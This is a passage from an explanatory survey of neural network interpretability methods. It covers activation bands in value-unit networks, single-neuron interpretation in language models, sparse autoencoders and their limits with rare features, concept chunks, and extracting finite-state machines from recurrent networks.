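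The chord-classifying network in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* shows how bands can arise. It has one input unit for each of the 12 notes in an octave and learned to classify 144 four-note chords. One of its hidden units has positive weights from six notes a whole tone apart, negative weights from the other six, and a centre near zero. Its activation is zero for 24 chords, between 0.11 and 0.20 for 48, and at least 0.99 for the remaining 72. Chords in the lowest band have all four notes in the same set of six, so their weights add up to a value far from zero. Chords in the highest band have two notes in each set, so their weights cancel.

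### A network that judges arguments

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues trained their network on 576 short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The network had to identify each argument's type and decide whether the argument was valid. It had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units, and the researchers could interpret almost all of its bands.

Hidden unit 8 was the clearest case. Its three bands contained 192 arguments each, and each band matched one logical connective:

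| Mean activation | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | or |
| 0.11 | if ... then |
| 0.82 | not both ... and |

The first two bands are only 0.08 apart. A gap that small on one of ten units would hardly affect the distances in a cluster tree, but it is easy to see on a plot of that unit alone.

Other units had less clear patterns. In unit 3, the 456 arguments with activations near zero had no definite features. Berkeley and his colleagues concluded that such bands contain the inputs a unit isn't sensitive to. In another band, with activations around 0.99, the first letter of the first premise always matched the conclusion, and the second letter always matched the second premise. A third band, at 0.81, had these two features and several others. It contained 12 arguments, all of the invalid form "Not D or A; A; therefore D". Two different letters chosen from four can fill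 the two places in 12 ways, so the band probably contains this fallacy with every possible pair of letters.

Every valid modus ponens, the form "If A then B; A; therefore B", produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units. Together, the definite features of those bands nearly reproduce the textbook rule. The connective must be "if ... then", the second premise must repeat the first part of the first premise, including any "not", and the conclusion must have the same letter as the second part.

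The textbook rule also requires the conclusion to agree with the second part on whether it contains a "not". Berkeley explains that the training set was too restricted for the network to need this condition. If so, the network might well accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B". He describes no test of such arguments, so it isn't clear whether the network follows the rule that the definite features suggest.

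### A network that answers questions about families

In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999), Piercey and Dawson applied the method to a task that Geoffrey Hinton devised in 1986. The network receives a person's name and a relationship, such as "Victoria, father", and must name the relative. Piercey and Dawson used six families with identical family trees and asked 52 questions about each, for a total of 312. Nine input units encoded the person by family, gender, generation and position within the generation, and 12 encoded the relationship. The network had only six hidden units, numbered 0 to 5, and it learned to answer every question correctly.

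Two of the hidden units responded only to the family. Unit 0 had six bands of 52 questions each, one for each family. Unit 4 had separate bands for three of the families, with the other three together near zero. The remaining four units responded to positions in the tree regardless of family, so what they learned applied to all six families.

Most of their bands were broad. In one of the families, Victoria's parents are Christopher and Penelope. Her husband James is the son of Andrew and Christine. The question "Who is Victoria's father?" falls into these bands:

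| Hidden unit | Questions in the band | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | None asks for an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | 12 | They ask for Victoria's father or mother |
| 3 | 36 | They ask for a parent of Victoria or James, or for the husband or wife of Andrew or Christine |
| 5 | 156 | The answer is male |

(The counts cover all six families, so "Victoria" here includes the person in the same position in each of the other five trees.)

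No single band identifies Christopher, but he is the only person who fits all four. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, in which several broadly tuned units together specify something precise. Changing the question to Victoria's mother moves only unit 5 to a different band, and the answer becomes Penelope.

The overlap of the bands shows that the hidden units carry enough information to answer the question, but it doesn't show how much each unit matters. An observer could work out the answer from units 2 and 5 alone, because "Victoria's father or mother" and "male" leave only one possibility. The output units' weights determine whether the network could still produce that answer without units 1 and 3.

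### Small bands and exceptions

The activity of units 1, 2, 3 and 5 doesn't depend on the family, so if one of their bands contains a question, it also contains that question's counterparts from the other five families. The smallest possible band therefore has six questions, and three bands are that size. Unit 3 has one for "Who is Victoria's brother?", and unit 5 has one for "Who is James's sister?" and another for "Who is Andrew's wife?" None of these questions is an exception, since other people in the tree also have brothers, sisters and wives.

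The questions about aunts and uncles are better candidates for unusual items, because each has two correct answers while every other question has one. In unit 1, all 24 fall in one band, along with 12 ordinary questions about Christopher and Penelope's son. In unit 5, the 12 questions about aunts have their own band, but the 12 about uncles share one with 144 others that have male answers. So a small band may contain unusual items, but many small bands don't, and some unusual items are in large ones.

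Small bands are also harder to interpret, because a few inputs can easily share features by chance. Suppose each input has 14 on-off units, as in the logic network, and each unit is on at random half the time. In a band of six unrelated inputs, any two input units have a 1 in 32 chance of always agreeing or always differing. There are 91 pairs of units, so about three binary definite features should appear by chance. With 12 inputs in the band, the expected number falls to 0.04. A band that contained only the word "pint" would be the worst case, since every property of "pint" would count as a definite feature.

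In the invented four-word example, a density plot of hidden unit 1 would show "tint" and "lint" in one band and "give" and "gibe" in the other, the same grouping as in the cluster tree. A plot of hidden unit 2 would show "gibe" by itself at 0.70 and the three words with short vowels between 0.25 and 0.40. The plots improve on the tree because a large gap on one unit can't hide a smaller gap on another. But they don't show that the output layer relies almost entirely on unit 2, so a researcher would still need the output weights to know which grouping matters to the output.

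### Are the bands symbols?

Berkeley's interest in the bands was partly philosophical. A conventional computer program works with symbols that each stand for something, such as a particular connective. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that neural networks work at a lower level, with what he called subsymbols. These are the activities of single units, and a network needs many of them to represent what a program would represent with one symbol. They take part in numerical calculation instead of symbolic operations.

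Unit 8 of the logic network doesn't fit this picture well, because one activation of one unit is enough to represent "or". Berkeley pointed out that this makes it a symbol under Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon's broad definition, which counts any pattern that can stand for something. It fails a stricter definition, from David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, which also requires symbols to combine with one another. Berkeley didn't choose between the definitions, but he concluded that if the broad one is right, the gap between symbols and subsymbols may be smaller than people had supposed.

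Piercey and Dawson replied that unit 8 is unusual, as Berkeley himself had said. In most networks of value units, a band corresponds to a mixture of conditions that nobody would represent with one symbol, as with unit 3 in the kinship network. Their main objection was that Berkeley looked only at what the bands stand for, not at what the network does with them. In the sentence "John loves Mary", the word "Mary" is a separate part that means the same in other sentences. A network has no such parts to rearrange, because its output units just add up weighted activations.

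Piercey and Dawson's example is Family 5, which has its own band on both unit 0 and unit 4. They say that without unit 0, unit 4 would not produce the right family name, although its activation would still stand for Family 5. This is plausible because the output units are also value units, which turn on only when their total input is close to their centre, and losing one of two contributions could easily move the total away. But they give no measurements for this ablation.

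Much of the disagreement is about what the word "symbol" means, which no experiment will settle. Piercey and Dawson are right that the meaning of a band doesn't determine how the network uses it. Density plots provide only descriptive evidence, so finding out how bands combine requires weight-based or causal evidence.

### Whether bands depend on the bell-shaped function

Berkeley says the method is specifically for value units. The bell-shaped activation function of these units encourages banding because it turns every total far from the centre into an activation near zero. Inputs with quite different totals can therefore end up in one tight band.

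Plotting a unit's activation can also hide a distinction between inputs. In the chord network, some chords in the zero band contain only notes with positive weights, and others contain only notes with negative weights. Their total inputs are at opposite extremes, but the plot puts them in the same band. Gunay (2000), in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, suggests plotting the total input instead, which would separate the two groups.

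*Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* notes that units without a bell-shaped activation function sometimes have bands too, and credits this finding to work by Berkeley and Gunay in 2004. If a unit receives on-off inputs through weights that take only a few different values, it can have only a limited number of totals, whatever function it applies to them. A hidden unit in a language model receives thousands of continuously varying values, so there is less reason to expect clean gaps between its activations.

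### Neurons in language models

Researchers who study single neurons in language models therefore tend to look at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, rather than at bands of activity. For a long time the results were discouraging. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts on the same neurons.

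Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate poles. This is natural in many current models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities and can have either sign. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of output weights by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two poles have opposite effects.

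In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many responses that seem unrelated are extensions of an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far down the range of activations the researcher looks. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might count those as separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this, describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and warns against taking the score too literally. The problem is similar to choosing bands by eye, but here the judge must also decide what the inputs have in common, without an exact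 definition like Berkeley's.

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. They read each neuron's output weights with the Jacobian lens and test these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

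A neuron's effect on the output can reveal what the texts that activate it have in common. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron promotes "John" in the output. An automated description based on the activating texts didn't mention the name.

Someone could reply that the two Johns are different people and that only the word is the same. The low figure of 1% depends partly on counting such cases as one concept. It also depends on the Jacobian lens, so it shares that method's limits.

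One practical way to test these interpretations is to use them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

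None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that it probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between concepts.

### Strong and weak activations

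In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's range an interpretation needs to cover. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model divided into experts, only some of which process each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones respond to it, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

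AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The model was 95% accurate at predicting whether the neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. In a harder test, the model estimated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token collection, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to most.

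The figure of 92.2% may not be typical. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. And because larger models have many more neurons, the number needed per token was about 20 times as high in the largest Gemma model as in the smallest. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction may require a very large number of descriptions. (Learned features don't automatically avoid this problem, since Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.)

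The weak activations correspond to Berkeley's bands near zero, which often had no definite features. In both cases, removing this activity might raise the average loss only slightly but still make the network fail on many exceptions. To find out, researchers would have to remove the weak activations and test the exceptions separately.

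## Sparse features as an alternative to clusters

K-means clustering puts each activation pattern into exactly one group. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the pattern down into a few features, so it can represent a word as both ending in "e" and having a long vowel without a separate group for that combination. The two methods are related, because k-means is a special case of the mathematics behind sparse features.

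### One centre or a few directions

K-means replaces each activation pattern with the centre of its group. If the centres are the columns of a matrix $D$, the method looks for the centres and groups that minimise

$$\sum_r \lVert x_r - D z_r \rVert^2$$

Here $x_r$ is the activation pattern for input $r$, and $z_r$ is its code, a list of numbers with a single 1 in the position of the chosen centre and 0 everywhere else. Sparse coding starts from the same squared error but allows several active entries with any weights, and charges a price for them:

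$$\sum_r \Big( \lVert x_r - D z_r \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_{ri}| \Big)$$

The columns of $D$ are now directions that add up to the pattern. A higher penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the method use fewer of them. If we allow only one active entry and fix it at 1, the penalty is $\lambda$ for every input, so it no longer affects the choice and only the k-means objective remains. For this reason, *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a generalisation of k-means.

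The four invented words, plus "find", illustrate the difference. The sparse code starts from a fixed offset of (0.125, 0.275) and has two directions, (0.755, 0.125) for a final "e" and (0.02, 0.30) for a long vowel.

| Word | Activations | Final "e" | Long vowel | Rebuilt pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tint | (0.10, 0.30) | 0 | 0 | (0.125, 0.275) |
| lint | (0.15, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | (0.125, 0.275) |
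| give | (0.88, 0.40) | 1 | 0 | (0.88, 0.40) |
| gibe | (0.90, 0.70) | 1 | 1 | (0.90, 0.70) |
| find | (0.15, 0.58) | 0 | 1 | (0.145, 0.575) |

"Gibe" belongs to both categories. K-means with three centres fits the first four words equally well, with one centre for "tint" and "lint" and one each for "give" and "gibe". But of those centres, the one for "tint" and "lint" is nearest to "find", so k-means puts "find" with the short vowels, as Bullinaria's tree did. The sparse code represents "find" as a new combination of directions it already has. The example favours sparse coding, since we chose the directions knowing what they should mean.

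The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they can combine directions. A thousand cluster centres give only a thousand groups, while a thousand directions give over 166 million combinations of three. Budd and colleagues show that sparse autoencoders lose some accuracy in exchange. A method that clustered the points and then ran a separate PCA in each cluster would reconstruct them better, but the first component in one cluster would be unrelated to the first component in another. A sparse autoencoder uses the same directions for all points, so each direction may have the same meaning wherever it appears.

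### Why there might be more features than neurons

Researchers turned to sparse coding because of superposition, the idea that a network could store more concepts than it has neurons. For example, three concepts could be stored in a plane as three directions of length 1, each 120 degrees from the others. To read a concept, we project the activation pattern onto its direction. If only the first concept is present, the three projections are 1, -0.5 and -0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves the right answer. If two are present, their projections are 0.5 and the third is -1, which still identifies them. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the pattern looks the same as if none were. Two dimensions can therefore hold three concepts if all three are rarely active together.

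Large networks have far more room to store features as nearly perpendicular directions, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network does store features this way when the features are sparse.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding in 1996 as a model of the visual system. It was slow because each new input required a separate search for its code. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) described a faster method, in which a network produces the code in one step and keeps only its $k$ most active units.

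### Training and labelling a sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoders that researchers later applied to language models have two layers. For an activation pattern $x$, the first layer computes an activation for each feature, and the second rebuilds the pattern:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ determine when it is active, and $c$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

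$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and stretching every direction to match.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The share of dead features, which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, was 2% in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest.

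Newer designs change how the autoencoder limits the number of active features. The original penalty shrinks activations even when this doesn't affect which features are active, so TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of features per input. Researchers still have to choose the size of the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this size is a setting of the autoencoder, separate from the number of features the model really has, which nobody knows.

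The features have no names after training, so researchers label them much as they label neurons, by having one language model write a description and another test it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. It also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label is accurate for less than 10% of the feature's activations, an estimate made by eye from a graph. Labels for single neurons have the same problem with weak activations.

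### How rare an item can be

An autoencoder will learn a separate feature for an exception such as "give" only if doing so reduces its training loss enough. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the best-known measurement of which concepts get features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. In all three autoencoders, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly rarer than once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens to have an even chance, an autoencoder would need about a billion live features.

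If the rule carried over to Bullinaria's reading network, an autoencoder would need about 12,700 live features to have one for the "i" in "give", which is only one of the 12,744 patterns in the training data. With that many features, it could store every letter of every word separately, which would explain nothing. Roughly 2500 live features might be enough to find the sub-rule for "-ind" words, because the data include at least five of them.

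Experiments with artificial data suggest that sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features even when the dictionary is large enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created patterns in 100 dimensions by adding up features from a list of 3200, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders exactly 3200 features and the correct number of active ones. The most common true features appeared in about one pattern in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

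The training objective explains much of this. Leaving out a feature reduces the autoencoder's accuracy only on inputs where that feature occurs, so ignoring one of the rarest features in this experiment increases the total error about 20,000 times less than ignoring one of the most common. Autoencoders can also miss features for reasons other than rarity. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

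Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, identify a second obstacle, which is speed. If an isolated feature is active in a share $\rho_i$ of inputs, ordinary training corrects its direction at a rate proportional to that share:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(d_i - d_i^*) = -\eta\,\rho_i\,(d_i - d_i^*)$$

where $d_i^*$ is the best direction and $\eta$ is a constant. Suppose that the second most common feature is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on through 16,384 features. The slowest part of the dictionary then takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Their method, BeFOND, in effect divides the update by the feature's frequency, which makes the rates equal under certain simplifying assumptions.

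BeFOND also accounts for overlap between features. Wet grass, for example, is evidence for both rain and a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain is the better explanation and the sprinkler becomes less likely. A standard autoencoder usually determines each feature from one weighted sum of the input, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that one such sum generally can't give a feature's exact probability when features overlap. BeFOND instead has active features suppress competing ones over several steps, which takes more computation.

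On artificial data with 16,384 true features, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of them best of the methods tested. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, expanding BeFOND's dictionary from about 16,000 to 524,000 features raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single feature from 77.1% to 78.9%. Two standard types of autoencoder gained only about 0.6 percentage points. The gain is small, and these classification tasks don't specifically test exceptions. Still, the results suggest that some of the failure to detect rare items comes from how researchers train autoencoders rather than from sparse coding itself.

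Measuring the effect of dictionary size requires a control, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by accident. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) finds that matching scores rise with size even for untrained autoencoders, so it subtracts the untrained score. It also reports that for one rare concept, birds with purple underparts, none of the four pictures retrieved for the best-matching feature showed such a bird.

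Different training runs may also find different features. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), larger dictionaries made more features reproducible but also strengthened the link between a feature's frequency and its reproducibility. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited computing power, the error could seem to have settled while the directions from different runs were hardly more alike than random ones. A feature that seems to represent a single exception should therefore appear in more than one run before anyone relies on it.

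### When an exception takes over from the rule

Giving a specific item its own feature can create a different problem. In the five-word example, "gibe" uses two directions, whose lengths add up to 1.07. A single direction of its own, (0.775, 0.425), has a length of only 0.88. It would rebuild "gibe" just as well with a lower sparsity penalty, so training would favour it if the dictionary had room. But then the feature for a final "e" would no longer be active for "gibe", even though the word ends in "e" and follows the rule.

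Researchers call this absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once those have their own features. A broad feature can also split completely, leaving separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole. If a feature for a rule doesn't respond to some cases the rule covers, those cases may therefore look like exceptions in the network even though the autoencoder's penalty on active features caused the gap.

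An autoencoder that learns only by reconstructing its data cannot learn some distinctions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, the data cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if every "-ind" word had a long vowel, an autoencoder could represent the spelling and the vowel as one feature, and the reconstruction error would not reveal that the network treated them as two.

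### Features that are active much of the time

Many autoencoders also learn dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. They are hard to label, and researchers suspected they were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) tested this by removing the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and training a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense features appeared. When they removed the same number of ordinary directions, dense features still appeared, so they come from the model's activations.

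Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent both directions along a line. Some of these lines track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others raise or lower the scores of words that begin with a particular letter. One pair was closely related to the model's certainty about the next word, and removing it changed that certainty.

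The most surprising group has no fixed meaning. In one text, the two members of a pair seemed to stand for facts about casinos and the search for a buyer, and in another for healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one member or the other and asked a language model which topic the resulting text was closer to. When the example topics came from the same text, it rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear for the pairs that worked best, compared with 53% to 80% when the topics came from other texts. The model being studied may use these directions to mark whichever topic is active. If so, a single label for the feature will be wrong in most texts.

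### Comparisons with probes and random networks

A trained probe is the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder for detecting a known concept. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on a practical task. According to Budd and colleagues, the team thought that autoencoders were still useful but that the field had probably invested too much in them. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that the method is meant to find concepts nobody has thought of, not to act on known ones. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the method harder to test, because there is no list of unknown concepts to check the results against.

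A similar dispute concerns steering. The AxBench paper reported that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at changing a model's behaviour. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, notes that another paper argued in response that autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights and found that the features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Thornton had made much the same complaint about cluster trees. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic labelling procedure, which can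 reward a feature for responding to one particular word. Even a random network passes that information on from its input.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In the third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table compares this third version with full training.

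| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of classifiers using one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These figures are less damaging than they look, because the third version isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2304 dimensions, that is enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, while an untrained direction would have a cosine close to 0. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to around 0.6. But in one comparison, single-feature classifiers still scored 0.70, as high as with full training, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.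 Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on autoencoders.

### Comparisons with neurons

The case for sparse features also depended on the belief that neurons are a poor alternative. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies made neurons look worse than they are by measuring the output of an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons), where the output weights have already mixed the neurons' activations together. In tests of subject-verb agreement, using the activations themselves reduced the number of units needed to reproduce the model's behaviour by a factor of about 100. Scoring each unit's contribution with RelP, their preferred method, closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

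Reading individual neurons may work because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, which makes a concept more likely to line up with a single neuron. The layer's output has no such preferred axes. Neurons are also already part of the model, so they need no extra training. An autoencoder has to be trained, and it always leaves some of each activation unexplained.

The result fits the evidence that many single neurons have one main function, but sparse features are still useful. The tests of agreement used four simple sentence patterns, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons to interpret easily. The residual stream also has no neurons of its own, so reading it requires finding directions some other way.

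### Going back to patterns across many units

Some researchers have returned to whole patterns of activity. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, look for chunks, which are patterns that recur across a group of hidden units. A pattern $h$ belongs to a chunk if

$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar{h}_C \rVert^2}{d} \le \Delta$$

where $C$ is the chosen group of units, $\bar{h}_C$ is their average pattern for the concept, $d$ is the total number of units and $\Delta$ sets how much variation to allow.

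To find the chunk for "cheese", the method averages the activations wherever the word appears and keeps only the units that always stay close to their average. This avoids the problem that put "give" next to "gibe" in the cluster tree. Across the invented words with short vowels ("tint", "lint" and "give"), hidden unit 1 ranges from 0.10 to 0.88, so the method would drop it. Hidden unit 2 stays within 0.09 of its average of 0.32, so the method would keep it. "Gibe" is at 0.70 on that unit, so it falls well outside the chunk. However, the method needs labels, and with so few words it could easily succeed by chance.

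In Llama 3 8B, chunks detected words such as "cheese" and "cheesecake" better than the single autoencoder features that responded most to them. The comparison favors chunks because a chunk can use thousands of units selected using labels. Chunks also predicted the 100 most common English words in several other models, but this is weak evidence that they would predict rare ones. When Wu and colleagues set the selected units to their average values for "cheese", the model tended to write about cheese. When they set the units to zero, the model could avoid the word.

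Chunks may be most useful for states that no single word defines. Wu and colleagues averaged the activations at the ends of sentences in 20 stories in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting chunk appeared in new stories with the same plot but not in stories that departed from it. A sparse autoencoder might spread such a state over many features, token by token, and the researcher would have to work out that they belong together. In another experiment, small recurrent networks learned sequences in which the letters "CD" called for different predictions in different words. Training increased the variety of chunks, apparently because the network needed different states for the same letters.

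Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may still blur a concept's patterns if the network uses different ones in different contexts. Their label-free version learns a dictionary of patterns and matches each activation pattern to the single most similar entry. This is k-means with a different distance measure, so an exception must still either share an entry with its neighbours or have its own.

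In June 2026, Anthropic described an experiment by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson that combines averages with sparse features. They averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the one trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model compared the two sets of features as full descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones, which often preserved specific words.

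## Following a recurrent network's states over time

Cluster trees, maps and sparse features mostly treat activation patterns as separate points. That suits Bullinaria's reading network, which receives a letter and its neighbours at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and has to keep track of what came before. Each item moves it to a new point in hidden unit space, so a sequence traces a path. Some researchers divide the space into regions and list the moves between them, while others study the path itself.

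### How a recurrent network remembers

A recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back into its hidden layer. If $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the list of hidden activations that results,

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $W$ holds the feedback weights, $U$ the weights from the input, $b$ the thresholds, and $f$ applies the sigmoid to each unit. The previous state $h_{t-1}$ depends in the same way on $h_{t-2}$, and so on, so each state depends on the whole sequence so far. Elman's word-prediction network works like this, which is why the same word could produce different activations in different sentences.

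The hidden state is the network's only record of past inputs. In automata theory, two states are equivalent if they lead to the same outputs for every possible continuation of the input. Two hidden states can be very close together without being equivalent in this sense.

### From clusters to a diagram

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) reported that a simple recurrent network could learn to recognise the strings of a finite-state grammar perfectly. This gave researchers a reason to look for the machine's states among the network's activations.

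In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues did this with text from a primary school reader. They replaced each word with one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or end of sentence, turning 106 sentences into a string of 643 categories. A recurrent network with nine hidden units learned to predict the next category and was right 69% of the time.

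They then sorted the network's 642 hidden states into clusters with k-means and treated each cluster as one state of a machine. For every cluster and input, they recorded which cluster came next and what the network predicted. When the same cluster and input led to different clusters, they kept only the most frequent transition. The machine predicted 43% of the categories correctly with six clusters and 60% with 18, and adding more didn't help.

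The diagram does show something about the network. In the eight-state machine, three states followed a noun, and they differed in how far into the sentence the noun usually came (on average, roughly the third, sixth or seventh word). But a plain table that predicted each category from the previous two scored 62% and needed only 42 rules, compared with 62 moves for the 18-state machine. That machine was also nine percentage points less accurate than the network itself. A likely reason is that it keeps only the most frequent move, so when a rare sequence shares a cluster with a common one, the machine follows the common one.

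### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, a paper from the early 1990s, Kolen argued that the problem with such machines has a more basic cause than a poor choice of clusters. In some networks, nearby states move apart exponentially. Kolen ran a network with three state units from each of a thousand starting states inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the states lay on both sides of the boundary that determined the output, and by the fiftieth, they had spread through the whole region the network could reach.

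A rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part has the same effect. Values that start at 0.300 and 0.301 stay on the same side of 0.5 for six steps, but at the seventh they are 0.400 and 0.528. Smaller regions only postpone the split. A machine built from the regions then seems to move between states at random, although the network is deterministic.

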